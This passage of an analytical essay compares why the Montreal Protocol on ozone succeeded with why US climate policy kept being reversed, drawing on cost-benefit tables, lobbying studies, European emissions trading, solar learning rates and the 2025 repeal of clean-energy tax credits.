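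Hodel's reported idea raised a fair economic question about whether preventing the damage would cost more than living with it. The president's Council of Economic Advisers studied this and found that the value of preventing skin-cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either industry's or the EPA's cost figures. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, called the study "a major break" in the internal dispute. Reagan, who had had a skin cancer removed from his nose two years earlier, approved a strong negotiating position in June.

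The EPA estimate that made ozone look so different from Kyoto reached the same conclusion. The dollar figures below, from Sunstein's table, are in billions of 1985 dollars and count only costs and benefits to the United States. The last two rows add the ozone losses for each case.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
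| **Costs** | – | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefits** | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| **Ozone loss by 2050** | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| **Ozone loss by 2100** | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

According to the ozone forecasts, the United States would mostly have delayed the damage by acting alone. By 2100, other countries' emissions would have made the damage nearly as great as if the United States had done nothing. Acting alone still looked worthwhile because many Americans would have lived out their lives before the worst of the damage.

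Nearly all the benefits were to health. Without controls, the EPA expected over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and over 25 million cases of cataracts. Cutting CFCs by half would reduce these to 200,000 deaths and two million cases. The estimate of five million deaths depends on decades of growth in CFC use and on people continuing to sunbathe as they did in the 1980s. In 2020 the EPA estimated that the ozone treaty would prevent 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans, less than half its original estimate.

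The other big assumption was the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future benefit. At 2 percent a year, preventing a death 100 years from now counts for about 14 percent as much as preventing one today, and at 5 percent it counts for less than 1 percent. The EPA chose a relatively low rate, which Sunstein interprets as a degree of altruism toward future Americans.

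A higher rate would have greatly reduced the total but probably would not have reversed the conclusion. Sunstein draws a rough global estimate from a 1997 Canadian study, which runs only to 2060 and puts costs at $235 billion and avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials at $459 billion. On those figures, the treaty would have paid for itself even if it had prevented no cancers.

### What the hole did for the treaty

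Delegates from over sixty countries met in Montreal on September 8, 1987. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. The delegates settled on a 50 percent cut for CFCs and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used to fight fires.

James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, who studied Britain's role, believe that the ozone hole "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations. The timing supports their view. The talks had been deadlocked through 1984, Farman's paper appeared in 1985, and a treaty followed in little more than two years. People could also picture a vast hole in the ozone layer, and DuPont first supported a freeze after the hole was discovered.

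Benedick, in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*, gives nearly the opposite account. He describes the treaty as a response to theories about future damage, since scientists could not yet explain the hole and the negotiators left it out of their calculations. They worked from a large 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. The review predicted large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives most of the credit for the 50 percent cut to a group of American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad.

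The terms of the treaty support Benedick's view. The EPA calculated at the time that emissions had to fall by about 85 percent just to stop CFCs from accumulating in the air, so the treaty's 50 percent cut would let chlorine go on rising. That cut was defensible if the models were right and the losses lay decades ahead, but it made little sense as a response to a hole that had already opened. Britain, France and Italy, the governments that most needed persuading, had also known about the hole for two years and still urged everyone to wait and learn more.

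The hole could still have mattered without appearing in anyone's calculations. It kept ozone in the news while Congress and the White House were deciding what to do, and it made further delay look riskier. Most likely, it hastened a treaty whose content came from the models, American pressure and the estimates of cancer. It is impossible to say how much it hastened the treaty.

The ozone hole's effect on policy after the Montreal Protocol is much clearer. On March 15, 1988, the day after the Senate approved the protocol, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. It also reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969 over the latitudes that include most of the United States and Europe. These findings came six months too late to have contributed to the protocol, although Sunstein lists the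 panel among its causes. They helped show that the new treaty was too weak, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs entirely.

### Where the substitutes came from

Nine days after the panel reported, and less than three weeks after Heckert's letter to the senators, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its products can't have changed much in those three weeks, but the panel had supplied the evidence that DuPont had promised in 1975 to act on. Ignoring that evidence might have exposed the company to lawsuits and a great deal of anger. The announcement is the best support in this case for the view that evidence of harm can lead a company to act, although the treaty already required DuPont to halve its CFC production.

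DuPont could make that announcement partly because it expected to have something else to sell. The common explanation that the ozone treaty succeeded because substitutes already existed is accurate for spray cans but not for refrigerants. Existing substitutes help explain why the United States could ban CFCs in spray cans so early. For refrigerators, chemists had known for decades about HFC-134a, which cools about as well as the main CFC refrigerant and contains no chlorine. But in 1987 nobody had a cheap way to make it, toxicologists had not finished testing it, and it did not mix with the oils in existing refrigerators.

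DuPont's spending on substitutes had risen and fallen with the threat of regulation. Once the protocol guaranteed a market, companies developed them quickly. Competing producers shared the cost of toxicity tests, and by the early 1990s both DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) were selling HFC-134a. By then ICI, whose interests the British government had been protecting, saw commercial opportunities in the new chemicals, and the European Community had come to support a rapid phaseout.

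Some substitutes came from outside the large chemical companies. Electronics companies had thought CFCs were indispensable for cleaning circuit boards. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that Petroferm, a small Florida firm, had a solvent derived partly from citrus peel that could do much of this cleaning. Other companies changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Innovations like these are a large part of why the phaseout cost less than the government had forecast.

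The simple version of the substitute explanation, that rules wait until a substitute is available, fits the aerosol ban but not most of what came after. Governments agreed to halve CFCs before replacements for most of the remaining uses were on sale. They had good reason to expect replacements, because the largest producer had named a date and chemists knew which compounds to try. The case therefore shows that regulation can turn a known candidate into a commercial product within a few years. It is much weaker evidence that regulation can produce a substitute when nobody knows what might work.

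The first replacements for CFCs, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still contain some chlorine, so countries later had to phase them out as well. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

### Production, chlorine and ozone since

Industrial countries stopped producing CFCs at the end of 1995, apart from small exempted uses such as asthma inhalers, and developing countries stopped by 2010. The world has phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

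The atmosphere responds much more slowly because the old gases are still in it. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to their levels before the hole. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if governments keep their policies in place. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

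The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery because it depends on the weather as well as on chlorine. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. Chlorine levels had hardly changed in a year, but the Ozone Secretariat explained that an unusually strong polar vortex had kept the cold air together for longer. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather with the chlorine levels of 2000 would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger than the 10.5 million it reached (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

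Weather also changes the size of the ozone hole, so scientists need a longer record and a more specific test to identify recovery. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used models to predict how ozone should increase at each altitude in each month if falling chlorine is the cause. They found the same pattern in satellite measurements since 2005. Natural weather variation would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

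The remaining threat comes mainly from a use that the treaty exempts. Factories may still make CFCs and similar chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products such as plastics. The treaty's negotiators assumed that very little would escape, but the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that emissions have been larger than expected. Feedstock leaks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, toward the 2070s, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

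## Climate change: why United States policy did not hold

In June 1988, three months after the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He attributed it to the greenhouse effect. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a group of scientists who review the evidence for governments, published its first report. The scientists were certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but expected unequivocal proof in the temperature record to take a decade or more. The United States had banned CFC aerosols on similar evidence, consisting of a well-understood mechanism and a forecast.

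Since then the federal government has tried a tax, a treaty, a cap, regulations and subsidies, and as of December 2026 little of this is left. The tax failed first. In 1993 Bill Clinton proposed taxing the energy content of fuels, mainly to reduce the deficit but also to discourage pollution. The House passed it by 219 votes to 213, but the Senate would not, and Congress settled for raising the tax on gasoline and other motor fuels by 4.3 cents a gallon.

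### Why carbon was harder than CFCs

Coal, oil and gas supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so a limit on carbon dioxide affects electricity, transport, heating, steel and most other things people buy. No single invention could replace fossil fuels in all these uses.

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs and expected to sell their replacements. A coal company often sells nothing but coal, and its mines cannot be used to make wind turbines. Its workers and the towns and state governments that depend on coal also stand to lose.

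The timing is bad for politicians too. Much of the carbon dioxide from a power plant stays in the air for centuries, and warming depends roughly on the total that people have ever emitted. One year's cuts hardly change the temperature, so a government that imposes them pays for them long before anyone can notice a benefit. (CFCs also build up, but a small number of factories could stop making them within a decade.)

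Much of the benefit of cutting American emissions also goes to other countries. Sunstein cites estimates that warming would cost rich countries 1 or 2 percent of their national income and poor countries 5 percent or more. Some economists expected American farmers to gain from warming. By contrast, the government expected ozone depletion to cause cancer in millions of Americans.

### What Kyoto would have cost

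The Kyoto Protocol would have required the United States to bring its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. The best-known estimates of what this was worth come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose figures Sunstein reports in billions of 1990 dollars:

| | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | 12 | 96 |
| **Costs** | 325 | 217 |
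| **Net benefits** | −313 | about −120 |

The American cost is higher than the world's because Russia and eastern Europe would have made money selling spare permits, which they had because their emissions collapsed along with their economies after 1990. The American cost would have fallen to $91 billion if every country could buy and sell permits, and risen to $852 billion if there was no effective trading.

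The benefits are small mainly because the treaty would have reduced warming so little. Nordhaus and Boyer expected a reduction of 0.03°C by 2100, since developing countries had no emissions limits and rich ones had promised only to cut emissions slightly below 1990 levels.

Critics thought these estimates of the benefits were too low. The economists Frank Ackerman and Ian Finlayson argued that prominent analyses understated the damage from climate change, and that a lower discount rate and modest changes in other assumptions would greatly raise the estimated benefits of cutting emissions. The British government's Stern Review of 2006 estimated the total damage from climate change at 5 to 20 percent of world output. The economist William Cline calculated that Kyoto's worldwide benefits would exceed its costs, although industrial countries would lose.

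Nordhaus and Boyer also judged Kyoto as if nothing would follow it. Like Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol started out too weak, but governments later strengthened it. If Kyoto had led to stricter treaties that included China and India, its value would have been much greater than they estimated.

These are good objections, and they could reverse the result for the world. Reversing it for the United States alone is harder. The benefits there would have to be 27 times as large to cover the central estimate of the cost, or about eight times as large with worldwide trading. American politicians of both parties already thought the treaty was a bad bargain. The Senate had objected in advance, Clinton promised not to submit the treaty without "meaningful participation" by developing countries, and Congress barred the EPA from spending money to implement it. In a March 2001 letter, George W. Bush rejected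 Kyoto and dropped his 2000 campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants.

### What the industry knew and did

An industry-funded study predicted that Kyoto would cost 2.4 million jobs and $2,700 a year per household, whereas an early Clinton administration analysis expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110 a year. Sunstein considers the industry figures "wildly inflated" but notes that they got a great deal of publicity.

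Oil, coal, car and chemical companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose binding limits. In 1995 its scientific advisers drafted a primer on climate science for members. They wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and for a human influence on climate "is well established and cannot be denied", although they stressed how hard it was to predict the amount of warming. They also explained why they found the main contrarian theories unconvincing, but the coalition removed that section before distributing the primer and continued to promote doubt about the science in public. The draft became public years later through a lawsuit.

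Exxon's scientists had been forecasting the warming since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts up to 2003 with later temperatures and found that 63 to 83 percent were accurate. Supran and Oreskes (2017) read 187 of the company's documents and found that about 80 percent of the internal documents and research papers that took a position accepted that people were causing the warming. By contrast, 12 percent of its paid newspaper editorials accepted this, and 81 percent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil accuses the researchers of choosing documents selectively. Its scientists did publish much of their research in journals, but few voters or senators read those.

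It is much harder to show how far this campaign changed policy. In June 2001 a State Department official met the coalition with talking points that included "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". But this may have been flattery, and Kyoto had no public supporters in the Senate. The industry was also divided by then, as BP, Shell, Ford and DuPont had left the coalition, which disbanded in 2002. Kyoto would probably have failed in the United States even without the coalition.

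Lobbying is more likely to have mattered in 2009, when the vote was close. That June the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have capped most American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, to cut emissions 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050. Some large companies, including DuPont and General Electric, had asked for such a law. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) used share prices and a betting market to estimate what each company stood to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with its lobbying spending. They estimate that lobbying by both sides lowered the bill's chances from 55 percent to 42 percent. The figures depend on their model, but they suggest that lobbying by companies likely to lose from the bill had more effect per dollar. Harry Reid, the Democratic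 leader in the Senate, gave up in July 2010 without a vote because he needed 60 senators to end debate and several Democrats from coal and oil states were unwilling.

### Regulations and subsidies

Barack Obama then turned to regulation. A president can regulate without a new vote in Congress, but the next president can rewrite the rules. Obama's Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to 32 percent below the 2005 level by 2030, largely by moving generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before it took effect. Donald Trump's EPA replaced it in 2019 with a weaker rule that covered only improvements at individual plants, and an appeals court struck down the replacement in 2021.

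In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the EPA could not make the country change how it generates electricity. The justices applied the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The EPA had such permission for ozone, but for carbon dioxide it had to rely on general language about air pollution.

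Joe Biden's EPA tried again in 2024 with limits based on capturing 90 percent of the carbon dioxide at coal plants that would stay open for many years and at heavily used new gas plants. In September 2026 Trump's EPA repealed most of these limits, as Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) describes, and proposed removing the remaining federal limits on power plants' greenhouse gases. A group of mostly Democratic states and cities sued two weeks later, according to Setty's *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (2026).

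Power plants had met the Clean Power Plan's 2030 emissions target by about 2019, although the plan was never implemented. Cheap gas and renewable energy accounted for most of the reduction. Downs and his coauthors measure a policy's depth by how much it changes what would have happened without it. By that standard, the plan was shallower than the fight over it suggested.

Biden's largest climate measure was a set of clean energy subsidies that officials expected to cost about $370 billion. It passed the Senate 51–50 in August 2022, with the vice president breaking the tie. In July 2025, Republicans ended many of the subsidies early in a bill that also passed the Senate 51–50. Both parties used a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement, so the subsidies could be cut as easily as they were passed, with only one party's votes.

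### The endangerment finding

Most of the federal rules rested on the EPA's endangerment finding of December 2009. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the EPA could refuse to regulate them only on scientific grounds. Obama's EPA then concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which legally required it to limit emissions from new vehicles. Trump weakened the vehicle limits in his first term, and Biden tightened them again.

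In February 2026, Trump's EPA repealed the endangerment finding, along with every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA justified the repeal by arguing that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

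The EPA had also planned to argue that the science was too uncertain, using a report by five scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. In January 2026 a federal court declared that the department's use of this group had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership. The EPA left the uncertainty argument out of its final rule. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that the repeal still depends on the scientific claim that the vehicles' emissions are insignificant. Almost any single source of carbon dioxide is small compared with the world total, so the same reasoning could excuse nearly all of them.

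This repeal could last longer than the earlier reversals. A new president can replace a weak rule with a strong one, but if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, later administrations could not use it to regulate them unless Congress changed the law. Companies might also lose some protection from lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a suit against power companies over their emissions, ruling that Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating them. The Harvard program expects that a narrower reading of the act could let such suits return.

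Twenty-four states, health groups, young people and an electric-vehicle association are challenging the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. On October 5 the judges refused the young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal during the case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

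### Europe kept its laws

European countries also ran on fossil fuels and stood to suffer less from warming than poorer countries, yet their main climate laws have lasted. The fifteen countries that shared the EU's Kyoto target of an 8 percent cut beat it, with average emissions in 2008–2012 about 12 percent below the base year. As of 2003, only France, Sweden and Britain among them were meeting their individual targets, and in 2007 Sunstein thought most EU members would miss theirs. The recession that began in 2008 helped reduce emissions, as did the collapse of East German industry before Kyoto was signed.

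The EU's main instrument is its emissions trading system, which began in 2005. Power plants and factories must hand in one allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU reduces the number of allowances over time, and companies can trade them. Governments gave out too many allowances at first, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. Later reforms removed much of the surplus, and the price briefly reached €100 in 2023. By 2024 the power plants and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005.

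Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, compared industries inside and outside the system. They credit the system with a reduction of about 3.8 percent of the EU's total emissions between 2008 and 2016. The effect was modest, but allowances were cheap in those years.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 passed the House of Commons by 463 votes to 3. It requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions about twelve years in advance, and an independent committee reports on whether they are meeting them. A Labour government introduced the act, and the Conservatives kept it through fourteen years in power. In 2019 they raised its 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, mostly because the country stopped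 burning coal for electricity.

Europe's record shows that climate policy can last even when the problem is this hard. Part of the reason may be that Europe had fewer fossil fuel producers to oppose it, since the EU imports most of its oil and gas and Britain had closed most of its coal mines before 2008. The EU's lawmaking procedure also helped. A carbon tax proposed in 1992 failed because EU taxes need every government's consent, but an emissions trading system needed only a large majority of governments. Repealing that system would also require a large majority, whereas a new American president can start rewriting the previous president's regulations immediately.

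These laws are now under political pressure. In late 2025 the EU postponed a second trading system, for heating and road fuel, from 2027 to 2028, and the European Commission proposed softening the 2035 ban on new gasoline and diesel cars. In October 2025 Britain's Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election. British policy would then lose the cross-party support that has protected it so far.

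### Emissions in 2026

The world's fossil fuel emissions may fall slightly this year. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), from an international team that estimates emissions every year, projects 38.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. Emissions could also rise, since the projection ranges from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). The team projects declines of 1.3 percent in the United States, 1.5 percent in the EU and 0.9 percent in China, and a rise of 4.4 percent in India. China produces 32 percent of the total.

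Much of the decline comes from oil, where the conflict with Iran has disrupted supply, so the decline may not last. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are also meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. But total emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tons. To bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035, according to UN figures in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Governments' current plans would cut them by 15 percent at most.

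## How cheaper clean energy changed climate policy

Solar power, the main alternative to coal and gas, went from expensive to cheap between 2010 and 2025, as the cost of electricity from a new solar farm fell 89 percent. The physics of carbon dioxide stayed the same over those fifteen years, and most of the benefit of cutting emissions still went to other countries and later generations. The price drop therefore allows a rough test of the substitute explanation. If climate policy had stalled for lack of a cheap substitute, governments should have tightened their rules as the price fell.

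The test is imperfect because American politicians also became more divided by party in these years, wars twice disrupted fuel supplies, and governments themselves caused much of the fall in clean energy prices.

### What clean electricity costs now

These worldwide averages come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables.

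| | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Solar** | $44 per MWh | −89% |
| **Onshore wind** | $33 per MWh | −71% |
| **Offshore wind** | $78 per MWh | −63% |
| **Large four-hour batteries** | $140 per kWh of storage | about −95% |

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is about what an American home uses in five weeks. The first three costs cover building, financing and running a plant over its lifetime. More than 90 percent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produce electricity for less than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant. Excluding China, which lowers the averages, solar costs $55 per MWh and onshore wind $51.

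China also accounted for close to two-thirds of the solar capacity the world added in 2025 and three-quarters of the wind. Renewables produced 33.8 percent of the world's electricity that year, slightly more than coal, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency put each at about 34 percent, with coal still just ahead.

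### Learning rates

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. That percentage is the learning rate. If the learning rate is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is the original cost times (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a learning rate of 20 percent, one doubling leaves 80 percent of the original cost, two leave 64 percent, and ten leave about 11 percent.

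Doubling cumulative output from one unit to two lowers the cost by the same percentage as doubling it from 512 to 1,024, but requires making only one more unit instead of 512. A government can therefore get a large percentage reduction for relatively little money by subsidizing a technology while its market is tiny.

IRENA estimates learning rates of about 34 percent for the cost of building solar plants and 25 percent for onshore wind. These estimates are rough, and the one for solar is 22 percent in China but 49 percent in Europe, probably because European installers bought panels that Chinese manufacturers had learned to make more cheaply.

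A learning curve doesn't prove that increased production lowers costs. Solar production has grown, and solar costs have fallen, at fairly steady yearly rates, so a rule that costs simply fall with time fits the data about as well. If that rule were true, subsidies would have done little to lower costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, tested both rules and found them similarly accurate. They prefer Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production, because it is reasonable to think that more effort brings more progress.

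Governments that subsidized solar power were backing one of the exceptions, because most technologies show no such improvement. Adjusted for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide has not fallen in fifty years of commercial use.

### Forecasts that were too gloomy

The economic models that governments relied on predicted only a small part of the fall in solar costs. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the actual rate was 15 percent. Over ten years, that rate reduces costs to 20 percent of their original level, compared with 77 percent at the average projected rate. Many modelers had also set a minimum price for solar,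 and real prices fell below it. These models, which informed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, made cutting emissions look more expensive than it was.

Way and colleagues made their own forecasts using Wright's law, after testing the method on 50 technologies. They estimated that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would save the world roughly $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, or $5 trillion at 5 percent, compared with keeping the existing energy system. These savings exclude any benefit from a cooler climate. They estimated about an 80 percent chance that the fast transition would be cheaper.

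Events since then have partly supported them. The price of solar panels fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, but IRENA attributes this mainly to Chinese companies building too many factories and selling at close to cost, which cannot continue indefinitely. In 2025 solar electricity did not get cheaper, because higher financing costs canceled out the savings on equipment. Batteries, however, got almost 30 percent cheaper in one year. IRENA expects the cost of building solar plants to fall by about 40 percent over the next decade, after falling 88 percent since 2010. It is much too early to check the trillions in savings.

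### Who paid for the price to fall

Solar cells were powering satellites in 1958, when they cost over a thousand times as much as they do now. For decades they sold mainly to users with no cheaper source of power, such as remote telephone stations. Germany did most to create a larger market. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Other electricity customers covered the cost through their bills. By 2010 Germany had about two-fifths of the world's solar capacity, despite its rather cloudy climate.

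Chinese companies supplied many of the panels, with cheap land from local governments and loans from state banks. The United States and the European Union responded with tariffs on imports they considered unfairly subsidized. China now has more than 90 percent of the world's capacity to manufacture solar equipment. It introduced its own guaranteed price for solar electricity in 2011, while the United States mostly used tax credits. Congress created a credit for wind power in 1992 and raised the credit for solar plants to 30 percent of their cost from 2006.

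Public money was only one reason solar panels became cheaper. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found that public and private research contributed most between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. But companies would have had little reason to build those factories, or to do much of the research, without the customers that subsidies created. Fear of regulation gave DuPont a similar reason to develop CFC substitutes, which took a few years rather than the decades solar needed.

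### Higher targets, and coal as well

As prices fell, several governments set higher targets for clean energy. In 2015, India raised its 2022 target for solar power from 20 gigawatts to 100, which it reached about two years late. The EU raised its 2030 target for the renewable share of its energy from 27 percent to 32 percent in 2018 and to 42.5 percent in 2023, by which time it also wanted to stop buying Russian gas. China reached its 2030 goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power six years early and then set a goal of 3,600 gigawatts by 2035.

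These targets are for building clean energy, and a government can meet them without closing any coal plants. The substitute explanation predicts limits on the harmful product, so the targets are weaker evidence for it than they look.

China is an example of what a cheap substitute can achieve without such limits. Its solar, battery and electric-car companies now form a large industry with a strong interest in more clean energy, and the government treats them as a source of growth and exports. Chinese emissions have been roughly flat since early 2024, after rising for most of the previous two decades. Yet in 2024 China began building more coal power than in any year since 2015. Officials worried about blackouts, and coal companies and coal-producing provinces still wanted the business.

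### The American subsidies that went to Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act, Joe Biden's 2022 subsidy law, was partly meant to win support for climate policy where it had little. It gave extra tax credits to projects in areas that had depended on fossil fuels. Republican districts were due to receive 85 percent of the law's investment and 68 percent of its jobs, according to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* by the think tank CSIS. The law's backers hoped that these districts' representatives would protect the credits whoever was president.

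Early in 2025, it seemed plausible that some Republicans would oppose repealing the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal. In March, a group of 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits, but all 21 voted for the final law that July (*The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy*, The New Republic, 2025).

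There were enough of them to stop the bill. The House passed its first version in May by 215 votes to 214, so one changed vote would have defeated it. According to pv magazine, the final vote was 218 to 214 with only two Republicans against, so the bill would have failed if two more had switched.

The law treated some credits differently from others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

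| Credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| **Electric vehicles** | Ended September 30, 2025 |
| **Home solar panels** | Ended December 31, 2025 |
| **New wind and solar farms** | Only for projects begun before July 5, 2026, or producing power before 2028 |
| **Clean hydrogen** | Construction must begin before 2028 instead of 2033 |
| **Factories making clean energy parts** | Continues, at about half the expected federal cost |
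| **New nuclear and other zero-emission plants** | Full credit if construction begins before 2033 |
| **Existing nuclear plants** | Continues |
| **Carbon capture** | Continues, with more money for reusing the carbon |
| **Biofuels** | Extended from 2027 to 2029 |

Most of the credits at the bottom of the table go to industries that already had powerful political allies before 2022, including electric utilities, oil companies and farmers. Car buyers and homeowners had no comparable organization, and ending the vehicle credits alone was expected to save about $190 billion over nine years. The factory credits are the best evidence that new beneficiaries had some influence. Thirteen House Republicans who voted for the May bill also asked the Senate to soften it, according to Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025). The House had given new wind and solar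 projects 60 days to start construction, and the Senate extended this to a year.

### Why the new beneficiaries did not save the credits

Of the 21 signers, only Don Bacon of Nebraska answered The New Republic's questions. He said he had to weigh the whole bill, and that making lower income tax rates permanent mattered more. The signers had to weigh local investment against the president's main tax law, and a handful of defectors could have killed it and would have taken the blame.

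Voters were unlikely to punish anyone for the cuts, because many did not connect the new factories with the law. A study described in Waldman's *Study examines why Biden failed to get credit for IRA* (2026) found that they tended to credit their governor. Harvard FAS reports that in the same study, half of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats thought green projects helped their local economy. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found that support for renewable energy rose among Republicans in places that qualified for the extra credits, though only from 2023. So the subsidies changed some opinions, but Republican members of Congress did not vote accordingly.

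Congress may have been able to cut the subsidies partly because they were so new. About 400 large projects depended on them at the time, according to figures from the business group E2 in The Spokesman-Review. Many of those projects had not opened, so the people they would have employed had little reason to call a member of Congress. If the law had lasted ten years, it might have had much stronger defenders.

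A 2023 House vote suggests that local factories can influence how representatives vote when their party has less at stake. The vote was on new tariffs on solar panels from companies suspected of avoiding duties on Chinese goods. Twelve Democrats and eight Republicans broke with their parties. CSIS found that each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its representative would support the tariffs. This pattern mainly explained the Democratic defections. But the solar industry was split on the tariffs, and no tax cuts depended on the vote.

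There was also a reasonable argument for cutting some credits. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simpler taxes, argues that most people who claimed the electric-vehicle credit would have bought the car anyway. Falling prices strengthen that argument, because a product that is already the cheapest option needs less help. Cheap substitutes can therefore make subsidies harder to defend, even though they can also make bans easier to pass.

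The U.S. federal government weakened its climate rules even after solar and wind power became cheap, so a cheap substitute was not enough to make policy last there. Low prices did make those reversals less damaging, because companies keep building what is profitable.

### What cheap solar cannot yet replace

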